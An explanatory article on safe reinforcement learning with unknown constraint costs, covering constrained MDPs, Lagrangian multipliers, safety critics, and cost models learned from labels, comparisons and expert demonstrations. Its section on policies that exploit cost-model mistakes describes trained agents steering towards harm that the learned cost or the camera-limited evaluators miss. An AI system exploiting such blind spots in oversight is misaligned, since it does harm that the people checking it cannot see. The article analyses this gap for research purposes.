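# Safety Critics and Lagrangian Penalties for Reinforcement Learning with an Unknown Constraint Cost

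## Learning under a limit on a cost that nobody can write down

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the software that steers a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must still score as high as it can, but it must also keep some harm, such as collisions or falls, below a limit that a person has chosen.

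One common family of methods learns two quantities. A safety critic estimates how much harm will follow an action. A Lagrange multiplier is the weight given to that harm in the training objective; training raises it while harm is above the limit and lowers it while harm is below. The pair suits problems in which nobody can supply a formula for the harm, which are common in robotics. Anyone can see that a walking robot has fallen over, but it is much harder to list beforehand every mix of posture, speed and terrain that leads to a fall. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) designed their method in *Learning to be Safe* for this kind of problem.

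### Policies, returns and critics

At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose its action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

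A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on. A Q-function gives the expected return if the agent takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. The true functions are almost never available, so the agent learns an approximation, called the critic, from experience. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a critic, and use the critic's estimates to work out which actions the policy should take more often.

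Algorithms also differ in the data they can use. An on-policy algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from steps that the current policy has just taken. An off-policy algorithm such as soft actor-critic (SAC) can also learn from old steps stored in a replay buffer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that on-policy training is usually more stable but gets less out of each sample. Getting more out of each sample matters more than usual when some samples are crashes, since an algorithm that needs fewer new steps may also need fewer new crashes.

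### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of this loop. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, attaches a second number to every step, the cost c, and adds a cost limit d. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected total cost per episode. The problem is then:

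maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and so is a problem for which at least one such policy exists. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the same problem with several costs, each with its own limit. (Control engineers often use "cost" for the negative of the reward. In a CMDP it is a separate signal.)

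Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give two reasons to keep the cost separate from the return. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high, and the return is the plant's yield. It seems wrong to them to measure an explosion in units of yield when it could kill people. Also, if the plant is controlled using a large negative reward for exploding, the operator still doesn't know how probable an explosion is, which a limit on the probability addresses directly.

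The definition is weaker than it may look. J_C is an average, so a limit of 0.05 failures per episode permits a failure in one episode out of twenty. The limit also applies to the policy the agent ends up with, and the policies it tried during training can be much worse. A policy gets no credit for staying further below the limit than it must. Spoor and colleagues relate this to earlier researchers' observation that safety requirements tend to saturate, so that nothing improves once the system is within bounds. That describes a torque limit on a motor fairly well, but it describes injuries poorly because each injury avoided matters.

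Discounting can weaken the limit further. Many papers discount the cost in the same way as the reward, so later harm counts for less. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as about 0.37. A policy that fails at that step in 10 per cent of its episodes therefore has a discounted cost of 0.037 and meets a limit of 0.05, although its real failure rate is twice the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki tried a variant that avoids this problem. It learns from the discounted risk but checks the undiscounted risk against the limit.

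### What "unknown" can mean

Papers use "unknown cost" for three different situations, and a method that suits one of them may be useless in another.

In most simulated benchmarks, the environment returns a cost at every step. The programmers have a formula for this cost, but the agent sees only its values at the states it visits. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) works in this setting, as do Spoor and colleagues, who train a Lagrangian version of PPO on Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. This is the easiest case because an ordinary value function or Q-function forecasts future cost once the reward in its definition is replaced with the cost.

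Often the only signal is that something has gone wrong. Geibel and Wysotzki assume a set of error states that end the episode, and define the risk of a policy as the probability of ending in one. Srinivasan and colleagues assume an indicator that equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Such a signal can serve as the cost in a CMDP. If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the total cost of an episode is either 1 or 0, so the expected cost is the probability of failure, and a limit on one is a limit on the other. The signal is hard to learn from because it contains so little information. A robot that came within a centimetre of a drop and a robot that stayed a metre away both receive a 0, and the critic has to learn from many episodes which earlier states tend to come before a 1.

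In the hardest case, the environment gives no cost signal, and people have to judge what was harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the threshold as unknown and replaces them with a cost function learned from human preferences. The learned constraint is meant to be functionally equivalent to the true one. This requires less than recovering the true numbers, since doubling every cost and the threshold together doesn't change which policies are allowed. But it adds a new way to fail, because a critic can predict the learned cost perfectly even when that cost is wrong about the harm.

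An agent that knows the cost only from experience will do some harm while it learns. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) criticizes Geibel and Wysotzki's approach because the agent must repeatedly visit error states, such as car collisions, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies, to estimate the risk. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that an agent must visit unsafe states to learn to be safe, and they try to choose where those visits happen. They first train the critic where failure is tolerable, for instance in simulation or with a slow-moving robot, and then transfer it to the target task.

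*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has a stricter goal, which is to respect the limit in every episode of learning. Its analysis assumes known bounds on how fast the cost, the reward and the environment's dynamics can change with the state and action, and on how complicated the dynamics can be. These assumptions are far weaker than a formula for the cost, but they are still knowledge that the agent did not get from its own failures. It is hard to see how any method could promise safety from the first episode without some knowledge of this kind.

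### A robot with two routes

For example, a robot has to deliver a package in each episode and can take a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut earns a reward of 10 on average and ends in a failure with probability 0.20. The detour earns 6 and fails with probability 0.02. Each failure has a cost of 1, and the limit is d = 0.05 failures per episode. The robot initially knows none of the rewards or probabilities. It could roughly estimate the shortcut's failure probability by taking it fifty times, but this would cause about ten failures, while the limit allows two or three over that many episodes.

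Subtracting a fixed penalty for each failure and letting the robot maximise what remains can make it either too reckless or too cautious. With a penalty of 10, the shortcut scores 10 − 10 × 0.20 = 8 and the detour scores 6 − 10 × 0.02 = 5.8, so the robot always takes the shortcut and fails four times as often as the limit allows. With a penalty of 30, the shortcut scores 4 and the detour 5.4, so the robot always takes the detour, which is within the limit but over-cautious. If it took the shortcut at random in one episode out of six, it would fail with probability 1/6 × 0.20 + 5/6 × 0.02 = 0.05, exactly the limit, and would earn 6.67 on average instead of 6.

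| Policy | Reward | Failures per episode | Score, penalty 10 | Score, penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortcut | 10 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Always the detour | 6 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Shortcut one time in six | 6.67 | 0.05 | 6.17 | 5.17 |

The mixed policy is the best one within the limit, but it doesn't score highest under either penalty. The effect of a penalty also depends on the size of the rewards. If the company doubles the reward for every delivery, to 20 for the shortcut and 12 for the detour, then with a penalty of 30 the shortcut scores 14 and the detour 11.4. The robot that used to take the detour now takes the shortcut, although the routes are as dangerous as before. A limit of 0.05 failures per episode would still mean the same thing.

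Trying more penalties is of limited help. The robot always takes the shortcut when the penalty is below a certain value, called the optimal multiplier, and always takes the detour when it is above. At that value the two routes tie, as does every mixture of them, so the robot has no reason to settle on one in six if it is only maximising its score. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the reinforcement learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári, gives the general argument. Folding the constraint into the reward produces an ordinary decision problem, which always has a best policy that never randomises, but in some CMDPs the best policy must randomise.

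The policy need not randomise much. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, for problems with one constraint, a fixed starting state and equal discount factors for reward and cost, some best policy randomises in at most one state, and there between only two actions. Szepesvári grants, however, that it is hard to get people to accept randomisation where someone has to account for the outcome, as with a self-driving car. An operator who insists on a fixed route has to take the detour and accept a reward of 6.

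### From known models to a critic and a multiplier

The mathematics of CMDPs predates most of the learning algorithms. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). According to its publisher, Routledge, it covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput in a network. The book includes a Lagrangian approach and an analysis of how much randomisation an optimal policy needs. But Geibel and Wysotzki point out that such dynamic programming methods require a known model of the environment, which the robot with two routes lacks.

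Geibel and Wysotzki's own method, first published in 2005, learns from experience instead. It multiplies the value by a weight ξ and subtracts the risk, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ per failure. On the robot's problem it would start at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, choose the detour, and find that its risk of 0.02 is within the limit. It would then raise ξ in small steps. Just past ξ = 0.045 the shortcut scores higher, but its risk of 0.20 exceeds the limit, so the search ends and returns the detour as the best feasible policy found. The method cannot find the mixed policy because they consider only deterministic policies, for efficiency and predictable behaviour.

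They tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid where moves went astray with probability 0.21 and the risk from each starting square was limited to 0.13. The safest policy had an average value of 0.442. A policy that ignored risk reached 0.46 but left two starting squares over the limit. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that kept every starting square within the limit. Safety reduced the value by at most about 4 per cent on this grid, so the test shows that the search works, but only on an easy problem.

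Most later work follows the approach of Borkar (2005) in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*. According to Spoor and colleagues, the policy and the value estimates change quickly while the multiplier changes slowly, so the agent has nearly adapted to one penalty before the penalty changes again. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, extended actor-critic learning under several limits to function approximation, which replaces a table of values with a formula, today usually a neural network, whose parameters the algorithm learns.

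In these methods, the critic estimates how many failures to expect if the agent takes a given action and then follows its policy. For the robot, that means learning the values 0.20 and 0.02 from observed failures. The multiplier sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one expected failure. If the multiplier is too low, the agent breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. The training procedure adjusts the multiplier by comparing the policy's cost with the limit d, so the designer has to choose only d. This arrangement depends heavily on the cost estimate. Suppose the critic has been trained on too few trips and estimates the shortcut's risk at 0.04. If the procedure uses that estimate to adjust the multiplier, it will keep lowering the multiplier because the estimated cost is within the limit, even though one trip in five ends in a failure.

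## Getting a cost signal from the environment or from people

A safety critic predicts total future cost, and to learn this it needs a cost for each step. Sometimes the environment supplies one. Otherwise, people judge the agent's behaviour, and the algorithm fits a cost model to their judgments to estimate the cost of each step. The critic, the multiplier and the policy then all use these estimates as if they were measured costs.

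| Signal | What the learner receives | What the algorithm fits | What then counts as cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | A number at every step | Nothing, or an average for each state and action | The number, or the average plus a margin |
| Failure flag | 1 at a failure, 0 otherwise | Nothing | The flag |
| Labels | A safe or unsafe verdict on a stretch of behaviour | A score for each step that explains the verdicts | The score |
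| Comparisons | Which of two trajectories is safer, plus safe or unsafe verdicts | Step costs whose totals explain the answers | The learned step cost |
| Demonstrations | Behaviour of an expert who respects the constraint | A constraint that explains why the expert passes up reward | Whatever the fitted constraint forbids |

### Costs and failures that the environment reports

If a sensor returns a cost at every step, the learner can use the readings directly, but they may be noisy, and at first there are few of them. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, average the costs observed for each action in each state and add a margin of √(L/2N), where N is the number of observations and L grows slowly with time. The learner uses this sum as the cost, so it treats an action it has rarely tried as dangerous. Their example is a Mars rover that has a model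 of how its actions will move it but must learn how hazardous each place is. If the transition probabilities are known and the learner starts with a safe policy, then with high probability every policy the algorithm runs meets the cost limit.

Shrinking a margin of this kind takes a lot of data. Suppose the detour in the example of the robot with two routes has a true failure rate of 0.02, and we want to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is within the limit of 0.05. The standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, with L ≈ 3) gives a margin of 0.17 after 50 trips and reaches the required 0.03 only after about 1,660. Bounds made for rare events need fewer trips, but still hundreds.

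A failure flag, such as a signal from a switch in the robot's bumper, doesn't require fitting a cost model either. The critic then has to learn which earlier mistakes led to each failure.

### One verdict for a thousand steps

If no sensor detects the harm, a person can watch a trajectory (the record of states and actions in an episode) and label it safe or unsafe. This takes the person little effort but gives the learner little information. If 5 of 1,000 steps were unsafe, a label for the whole trajectory also marks the 995 harmless steps as unsafe. Working out which steps made the trajectory unsafe is called credit assignment.

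Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, propose Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The algorithm assumes that the cost limit is known and that each step costs either 0 or 1. In each round, the current policy produces trajectories, an evaluator judges some of them, the algorithm updates the cost model, and PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with a learned multiplier) updates the policy using the estimated costs. The evaluator sees a whole trajectory, then judges it in segments, calling a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. This rule is less subjective than asking how bad a segment was overall.

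The natural model estimates the probability p(s, a) that action a in state s is safe, then multiplies p over a segment's steps to get the probability that the whole segment is safe. Training would choose p to make the evaluator's verdicts as likely as possible. This becomes numerically unstable for long segments. If every p starts near 0.5, the product over 1,000 steps is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Chirra and colleagues found that the gradients used to update the network quickly vanished or exploded.

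RLSF changes the loss term for unsafe segments. The original term uses 1 − Πp, the probability that at least one step was unsafe, where p is the estimated probability that a step is safe. RLSF instead uses Π(1 − p), the probability that every step was unsafe. Nearly every unsafe segment contains some safe steps, but labeling every step in it unsafe lets RLSF train an ordinary classifier on individual steps. The new loss is never smaller than the original, so reducing it also limits the original.

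The classifier can still separate the steps because an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, while a harmless one usually appears in both kinds. The best value of p for a step is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments, and the step gets a cost of 1 if this share is below one half. Suppose every trajectory passes through the same harmless doorway once. If 300 of 500 trajectories are safe, the doorway's share is 0.6 and its cost is 0, but if only 200 are safe, its share is 0.4 and its cost is 1. Trajectory labels therefore work badly while most trajectories are unsafe, which is when the labels are most needed.

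With shorter segments, fewer harmless steps are labelled unsafe. If the 5 unsafe steps fall in one segment of 50, only 45 harmless steps are labelled unsafe with them, but the evaluator has to label 20 segments instead of one. Chirra and colleagues used a label for every step in a driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe.

RLSF also limits how many trajectories the evaluator sees. It converts each state into a short code, so that similar states tend to share a code, and counts a state as novel if its code has never appeared in the labelled data. Only trajectories with enough novel states go to the evaluator, on the reasoning that the cost model is most likely to be wrong about states it has not been trained on. The number of queries falls automatically as the policy stabilizes. In experiments with a similar number of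 queries, about 2,000, this rule beat both random selection and selecting the trajectories about which the model was least certain.

### Phantom cost

If the labels are correct and cover every state, RLSF's cost model can assign a cost to safe steps but never labels an unsafe step safe. A policy that meets the limit on estimated cost therefore also meets it on true cost. The proof assumes an ideal classifier, and a neural network trained on finite data can label unsafe steps safe.

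False alarms add up over a long episode. A cost model that flags just 1 per cent of harmless steps as unsafe adds about 10 units of false cost to an episode of 1,000 steps. If the limit is 25, the policy can incur only 15 units of real cost before the multiplier starts to rise. At 2.5 per cent, false cost uses up the whole limit, and training keeps sacrificing reward to remove harm that isn't there. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a model that labelled every step harmless would still be 99.5 per cent accurate on an episode with 5 unsafe steps.

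*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports that RLSF greatly overestimated cost on Goal, a simulated task in which a robot drives to a target among hazards. The true cost averaged 8.2 per episode, well within the limit of 20, but the estimated cost was 89.5, about 81 units too high over 1,000 steps. The robot earned a return of 5.8, against 23.5 for a learner given the true cost. The paper attributes this to verdicts that each covered a long segment. When Chirra and colleagues ran the same task with a limit of 40 and a verdict on every step, RLSF earned an average return of 24.7, against 26.2 for the best run of the true-cost learner.

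A designer could compensate for phantom cost by raising the limit by the same amount, but nobody knows that amount in advance. Chirra and colleagues raised the limit by a constant on one task and got better returns. However, an increase larger than the phantom cost allows real harm.

On seven of the 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF reached at least about 80 per cent of the performance of the best run by a learner given the true cost. The comparison is demanding because it sets RLSF's average over six runs against the other learner's best run. However, the tasks where the evaluator judged whole episodes all had a cost limit of zero and a simple constraint on position or speed, so the learner had to find a boundary and stay behind it. The obstacle tasks had limits of 35 or 40, and the evaluator judged every step. On Goal, this required nearly eight million verdicts, covering about 7,900 trajectories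 of 1,000 steps each. A script that knew the true cost supplied them. A person could mark whole stretches at once, but would still have to watch every step.

The labelling effort looks more worthwhile because one cost model could be reused on a different robot. The researchers trained the model with a simple robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards, giving the model only features of the surroundings as input. They then used it unchanged to train a four-legged robot. On Goal, the four-legged robot averaged a return of 1.20 with the learned cost and 1.45 with the true cost, at similar levels of harm.

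### When the limit is unknown too

RLSF requires a known limit, but a person who can say that an episode went too far often can't say how many units of harm would have been acceptable. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns from one verdict per trajectory, which is "safe" if the total cost stayed within a budget that the learner never sees. Unlike in RLSF, a safe trajectory may therefore contain some harmful steps.

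Their simpler model estimates a cost for each step and a budget, and predicts "safe" when an episode's total cost is below the budget. Many pairs of cost and budget estimates fit the labels equally well. For example, if every episode has 1,000 steps, adding 0.01 to every step's cost and 10 to the budget changes no prediction.

The main method, TraCeS, estimates how the chance of a "safe" verdict changes during an episode. Let P_t be the estimated probability that the trajectory is still within budget after step t. The score of step t is P_t / P_(t−1). If the probability stays at 0.96, the score is 1 and the step gets no blame. If it drops from 0.96 to 0.48, the score is 0.5. The product of the scores is the probability for the whole trajectory, because each denominator cancels the previous numerator. Training can therefore fit the product to the trajectory's single verdict while producing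 a score for every step. No score may exceed 1, which assumes that later good behaviour cannot undo earlier harm.

The learner treats the negative logarithm of the score as the cost, so a score of 1 gives a cost of 0 and a score of 0.5 gives a cost of 0.69. Low and Kumar require at least 90 per cent of trajectories to be safe, which they turn into a limit of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, on the average total cost. This limit is stricter than the original requirement. A trajectory with a 1 per cent chance of being safe has a cost of 4.6, so at most about one in 44 trajectories could be like this, even if all the others had zero cost. But their final formula also discounts the costs, which gives late steps less weight and can undo the extra strictness.

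Whether a step breaks the budget depends on how much harm came before it, so TraCeS keeps a running summary of the trajectory and gives it to the policy and the critic along with the current state. The learned scores reflect this dependence. They put most of the blame on the few steps after the true total passes the budget, although the earlier harmful steps used up just as much of it.

Low and Kumar first trained the model to about 95 per cent accuracy on an existing collection of trajectories. During policy training, the model outputs a spread as well as a score, and the algorithm selects for labelling the trajectories whose spread is large relative to their total. It then retrains the model on these and on old examples, to keep it accurate on the old ones. Labelling every trajectory instead gave similar results.

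Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost budget of 25. TraCeS kept the average true cost below 25 on all of them. The simpler model exceeded 25 on seven tasks and averaged 284 on one of these, Hopper. TraCeS earned between 79 and 99 per cent of the true-cost learner's reward on 11 tasks, and more than that learner on Hopper. The true-cost learner is a weaker comparison than it appears, since its own average cost was above 25 on five tasks. RLSF was given the budget, but its average cost was often far below it, and was only 1.6 on one task.

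The verdicts again came from a script. A person probably could not distinguish an episode with 24 harmful steps from one with 26, as the script can, and a person's idea of "too much" may change from day to day.

### When people know the form of the rule

Sometimes people know what kind of rule applies but not the numbers in it. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) starts from a template in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities behave over time. For a robot driving in a circle, the template is "the robot's x-position always stays between two boundaries", with both boundaries unknown.

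An expert labels a few trajectories as safe or unsafe. The algorithm looks for boundaries for a safety rule that minimise the average of two error rates: the share of safe trajectories the rule rejects and the share of unsafe ones it accepts. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new guess by weighing promising values against uncertain ones. Every step that violates the resulting rule has a cost of 1. A Lagrangian method trains a policy with these costs, the expert labels some of the policy's trajectories, and the loop repeats until enough of them are safe. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier version by the same researchers, searched for rules with an evolutionary algorithm in grid worlds.

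The template removes most of the credit problem because the labels have to determine only two numbers, instead of a cost for every possible step. On Goal they have to determine 16, the coordinates of eight hazards. Yifru and Baheri report that the policies performed almost as well as policies trained with full knowledge of the constraint. But the method depends on the template being right. A rule about position cannot express a danger that comes from speed, no matter how many trajectories the expert labels.

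### Comparing trajectories

People may find it easier to say which of two trajectories was safer than to judge one by itself. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to learn from these comparisons, and it is also common in cost models for text. If the estimated step costs add up to C₁ for the first trajectory and C₂ for the second, the model predicts that people will judge the first safer with probability σ(C₂ − C₁), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. For total costs of 1 and 3, this probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the estimated step costs to fit the predictions to people's answers.

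Comparisons between trajectories cannot determine the cost limit on their own, because adding the same amount to both trajectories' total costs leaves every prediction unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* therefore also collects a safe or unsafe label for each trajectory. Its method, PbCRL, treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory at the limit, whose total learned cost is set to 0. Safe trajectories should have totals below 0 and unsafe ones above, and the policy must keep its average total cost at or below 0.

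The model can label and compare every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose the true limit is 20 and four episodes cost 10, 10, 10 and 70. Their average of 25 exceeds the limit. If the model assigns them −1, −1, −1 and +2.5, the average is −0.125, so the policy appears to meet the limit. The paper argues that real costs often look like this because one accident tends to lead to others, so a few episodes are far worse than the rest.

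PbCRL addresses this with a "dead zone" of width δ, which means that the loss pushes an unsafe trajectory's total above δ rather than just above 0. In the example, a δ of 1 could move the last episode from +2.5 to +3.5, which would raise the average to +0.125, above the limit. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share that the evaluator labels unsafe. Another term in the loss rewards variation in the estimated costs, since a nearly flat cost is little help in determining how the policy should change. Without this term, the return on Goal fell from 23.4 to 20.7.

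| Task and true limit | True cost known | PbCRL | RLSF | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

Each cell gives the average return followed by the average true cost. The plain model's policies exceeded the true cost limit on all three tasks, while their learned cost was close to the learned limit of 0. On Button, the plain model's labels were 82 per cent accurate and PbCRL's were 80 per cent accurate, so choosing by label accuracy would have meant picking the worse cost model.

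PbCRL's results are good, but the dead zone cannot recover information missing from the labels. If the fourth episode had cost 40 instead of 70, the average would have been 17.5 and the policy acceptable, but every label and comparison would have been the same, so no method could distinguish the two cases from those answers alone. A δ of 1 worked well on the benchmark and a δ of 2 made the policy over-cautious, but the designers could check this only because they had the true costs. Low and Kumar's requirement that 90 per cent of episodes be safe avoids this problem because the labels show how many episodes are safe, but it doesn't limit how bad the others are.

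PbCRL also relied on data that a real project might lack. Of its 20,000 queries, 18,000 were about trajectories collected beforehand from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, the same kind of agent the experiments use as the true-cost learner. Someone who doesn't know the cost would have to find trajectories near the limit another way.

### Learning from an expert who respects the constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning requires the most from people. They have to perform the task well and safely, and the algorithm infers the constraint from what they avoid. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a motorway, where the proper distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. A good driver keeps that distance without being able to write a formula for it.

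The usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint, which at first forbids nothing. Then it extends the constraint to places where the policy goes and the expert doesn't. It repeats both steps until the policy behaves like the expert. In the delivery example, the untrained constraint lets the robot take the shortcut for a reward of 10. The expert always takes the detour for 6, so the algorithm infers that something about the shortcut must be forbidden.

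This inference only works if the reward is right. If the expert's detour also passed a charging station that the reward left out, the algorithm would mistake a preference for a prohibition. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods assume the reward is known. Even with a known reward, the demonstrations don't show which part of the shortcut is dangerous or how dangerous it is. If the expert's limit allows some harm, as with a driver who takes the shortcut one time in six, a place isn't necessarily safe because the expert went there.

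Some of this ambiguity comes from not having explored enough. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines the set of all constraints consistent with the expert's behaviour and proposes two ways of exploring that limit how many samples the inference needs. Finding an expert can be a bigger obstacle. Chirra and colleagues point out that people can't easily demonstrate a task for a robot whose body is very different from their own, though they can still judge what it does.

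### Policies that exploit the cost model's mistakes

A cost model that overestimates risk makes the policy too careful. Underestimating risk is more dangerous, because training steers the policy towards the harm the model misses. Suppose the shortcut has a north and a south entrance, each with a failure probability of 0.20, and all the labelled failures happened at the north one. The cost model might put the risk of the south entrance at 0.02. That entrance then appears as safe as the detour but still earns the shortcut's reward, so training sends the robot through it nearly every time. A model with a small average error on old trajectories can be badly wrong about those the new policy produces.

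Labelling the new policy's behaviour corrects this kind of error. PbCRL labels a small batch of current trajectories at regular intervals. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compares it with a version whose cost model stays fixed after the first 18,000 queries. On Goal, the fixed version had an average true cost of 22.7, above the limit of 20, while the updated version had 18.5. On Push, where the limit was 35, the fixed version had 37.5 and the updated version 34.9. The drift was modest on both tasks, perhaps because the early trajectories already resembled those of a good policy.

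The correction comes late, since the robot must fail at the south entrance before anyone can label the failure. It also fixes only underestimates of cost. Chirra and colleagues explain that a policy visits places whose cost the model underestimates, and so collects the labels that expose the error. It avoids places whose cost the model overestimates, so it never collects the labels that would show they are harmless. They suggest this as one reason their policies became over-cautious when the algorithm kept only about the last two rounds of labels. The other is that the model forgets what it learned from the discarded labels.

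The choice of queries can also leave errors in the cost model uncorrected. RLSF requests labels for unfamiliar states, so a policy that exploits an error on familiar states may trigger no new queries. TraCeS requests labels where the model is uncertain, so it can miss errors the model makes with confidence. Labelling a few extra trajectories, chosen at random from the current policy, would guard against both problems.

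Enough labels may average out random errors, but more labels cannot correct a mistake that evaluators make every time. If evaluators watch through a camera that doesn't show the robot scraping a wall, they will label the scrapes safe in every round, and the policy can keep scraping the wall whenever that earns more reward. In all the robot experiments described here that used labels or comparisons, a script with access to the true cost stood in for the evaluator. Chirra and colleagues call for tests with real people, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* lists error-free feedback among its assumptions.

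## Training the safety critic

A sensor, a failure flag or a cost model gives the cost of a single step. An agent also needs to know how much harm will follow an action many steps later, and a classifier that labels states safe or unsafe cannot predict this. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on a point that moves along a line, must stay within 1 unit of the centre, and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. When the point is at position 0.8 and moving outwards at speed 0.9, it needs 0.405 units to stop and has only 0.2 left, so no action can keep it within the limit. A classifier would still correctly label its current state safe, because the point has not yet crossed the limit.

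Classifying the next state instead of the current one gives the warning only one step earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes the same problem in walking robots, where a slight scuff of the foot may not cause a fall at once but may leave the robot unable to recover several steps later.

### Two equations for future harm

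Let s′ be the next state and a′ the action the agent takes there. A critic of total cost should satisfy

Q_C(s, a) = c + γ E[Q_C(s′, a′)],

where c is the cost of the current step and E averages over the possible next states and actions. The harm to expect from now on is the harm of this step plus the discounted harm from the next step onwards.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for rewards, uses a similar equation but takes the maximum over next actions because the agent will pick the best one. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, point out that this makes no sense for costs, which the agent isn't trying to maximise. They instead average over the actions the current policy would take. Because the critic predicts only future costs, they add the cost already incurred in the episode before comparing the total with the limit.

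If the only signal is a failure flag I(s), the critic should satisfy

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

In a failed state, I(s) is 1, so the second term is zero and Q equals 1 regardless of what happens after the failure. Srinivasan and colleagues use this equation. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) also use it in *Recovery RL* and note that with γ = 1 the critic gives the probability of ever failing.

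The two critics differ most when harm can repeat. If a robot scrapes along a wall for 30 steps at a cost of 1 per step, its undiscounted total cost is 30, but its failure probability is 1. The cost critic therefore suits a limit on the amount of harm, while the failure critic suits a limit on the chance of an accident. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a collection of safe reinforcement learning methods for self-driving cars, keeps the factor (1 − I(s)) even though its episodes continue after a failure, because the factor caps the critic's estimates, which prevents overestimation.

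### Fitting the critic to stored experience

The algorithm can't compute the average E because it doesn't know how the environment behaves. It stores every transition (the state, the action, the cost or flag, and the next state) in a replay buffer, then draws random batches from it. For each transition it computes a target,

y = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ Q̄(s′, a′),

and adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the average of (Q(s, a) − y)². For a cost critic, the target is c + γ Q̄_C(s′, a′).

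Q̄ is the target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. Without it, every update to the critic would immediately change the targets too, which could make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues move the copy a small fraction of the way towards the current critic at each update.

With these targets, the critic learns about a failure one step at a time, working backwards. Suppose a robot falls at step 20, γ is 0.9, and the critic's estimates all start at 0. The target for step 20 is 1. Once the critic has learned this, the target for step 19 becomes 0.9, then the target for step 18 becomes 0.81, and so on. After about twenty rounds of learning, the estimate for an action at step 0 that made the fall inevitable reaches 0.12.

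### What the discount hides

The estimate for a failure that is certain to happen n steps ahead is γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reaching a safe region when nothing is random, and shows that the estimate approaches the true value of 1 only as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the agent rejects every action whose estimated risk exceeds 0.2:

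| Discount factor | Certain failure in 5 steps | In 20 steps | In 100 steps | Farthest certain failure the agent rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 4 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 15 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 160 steps |

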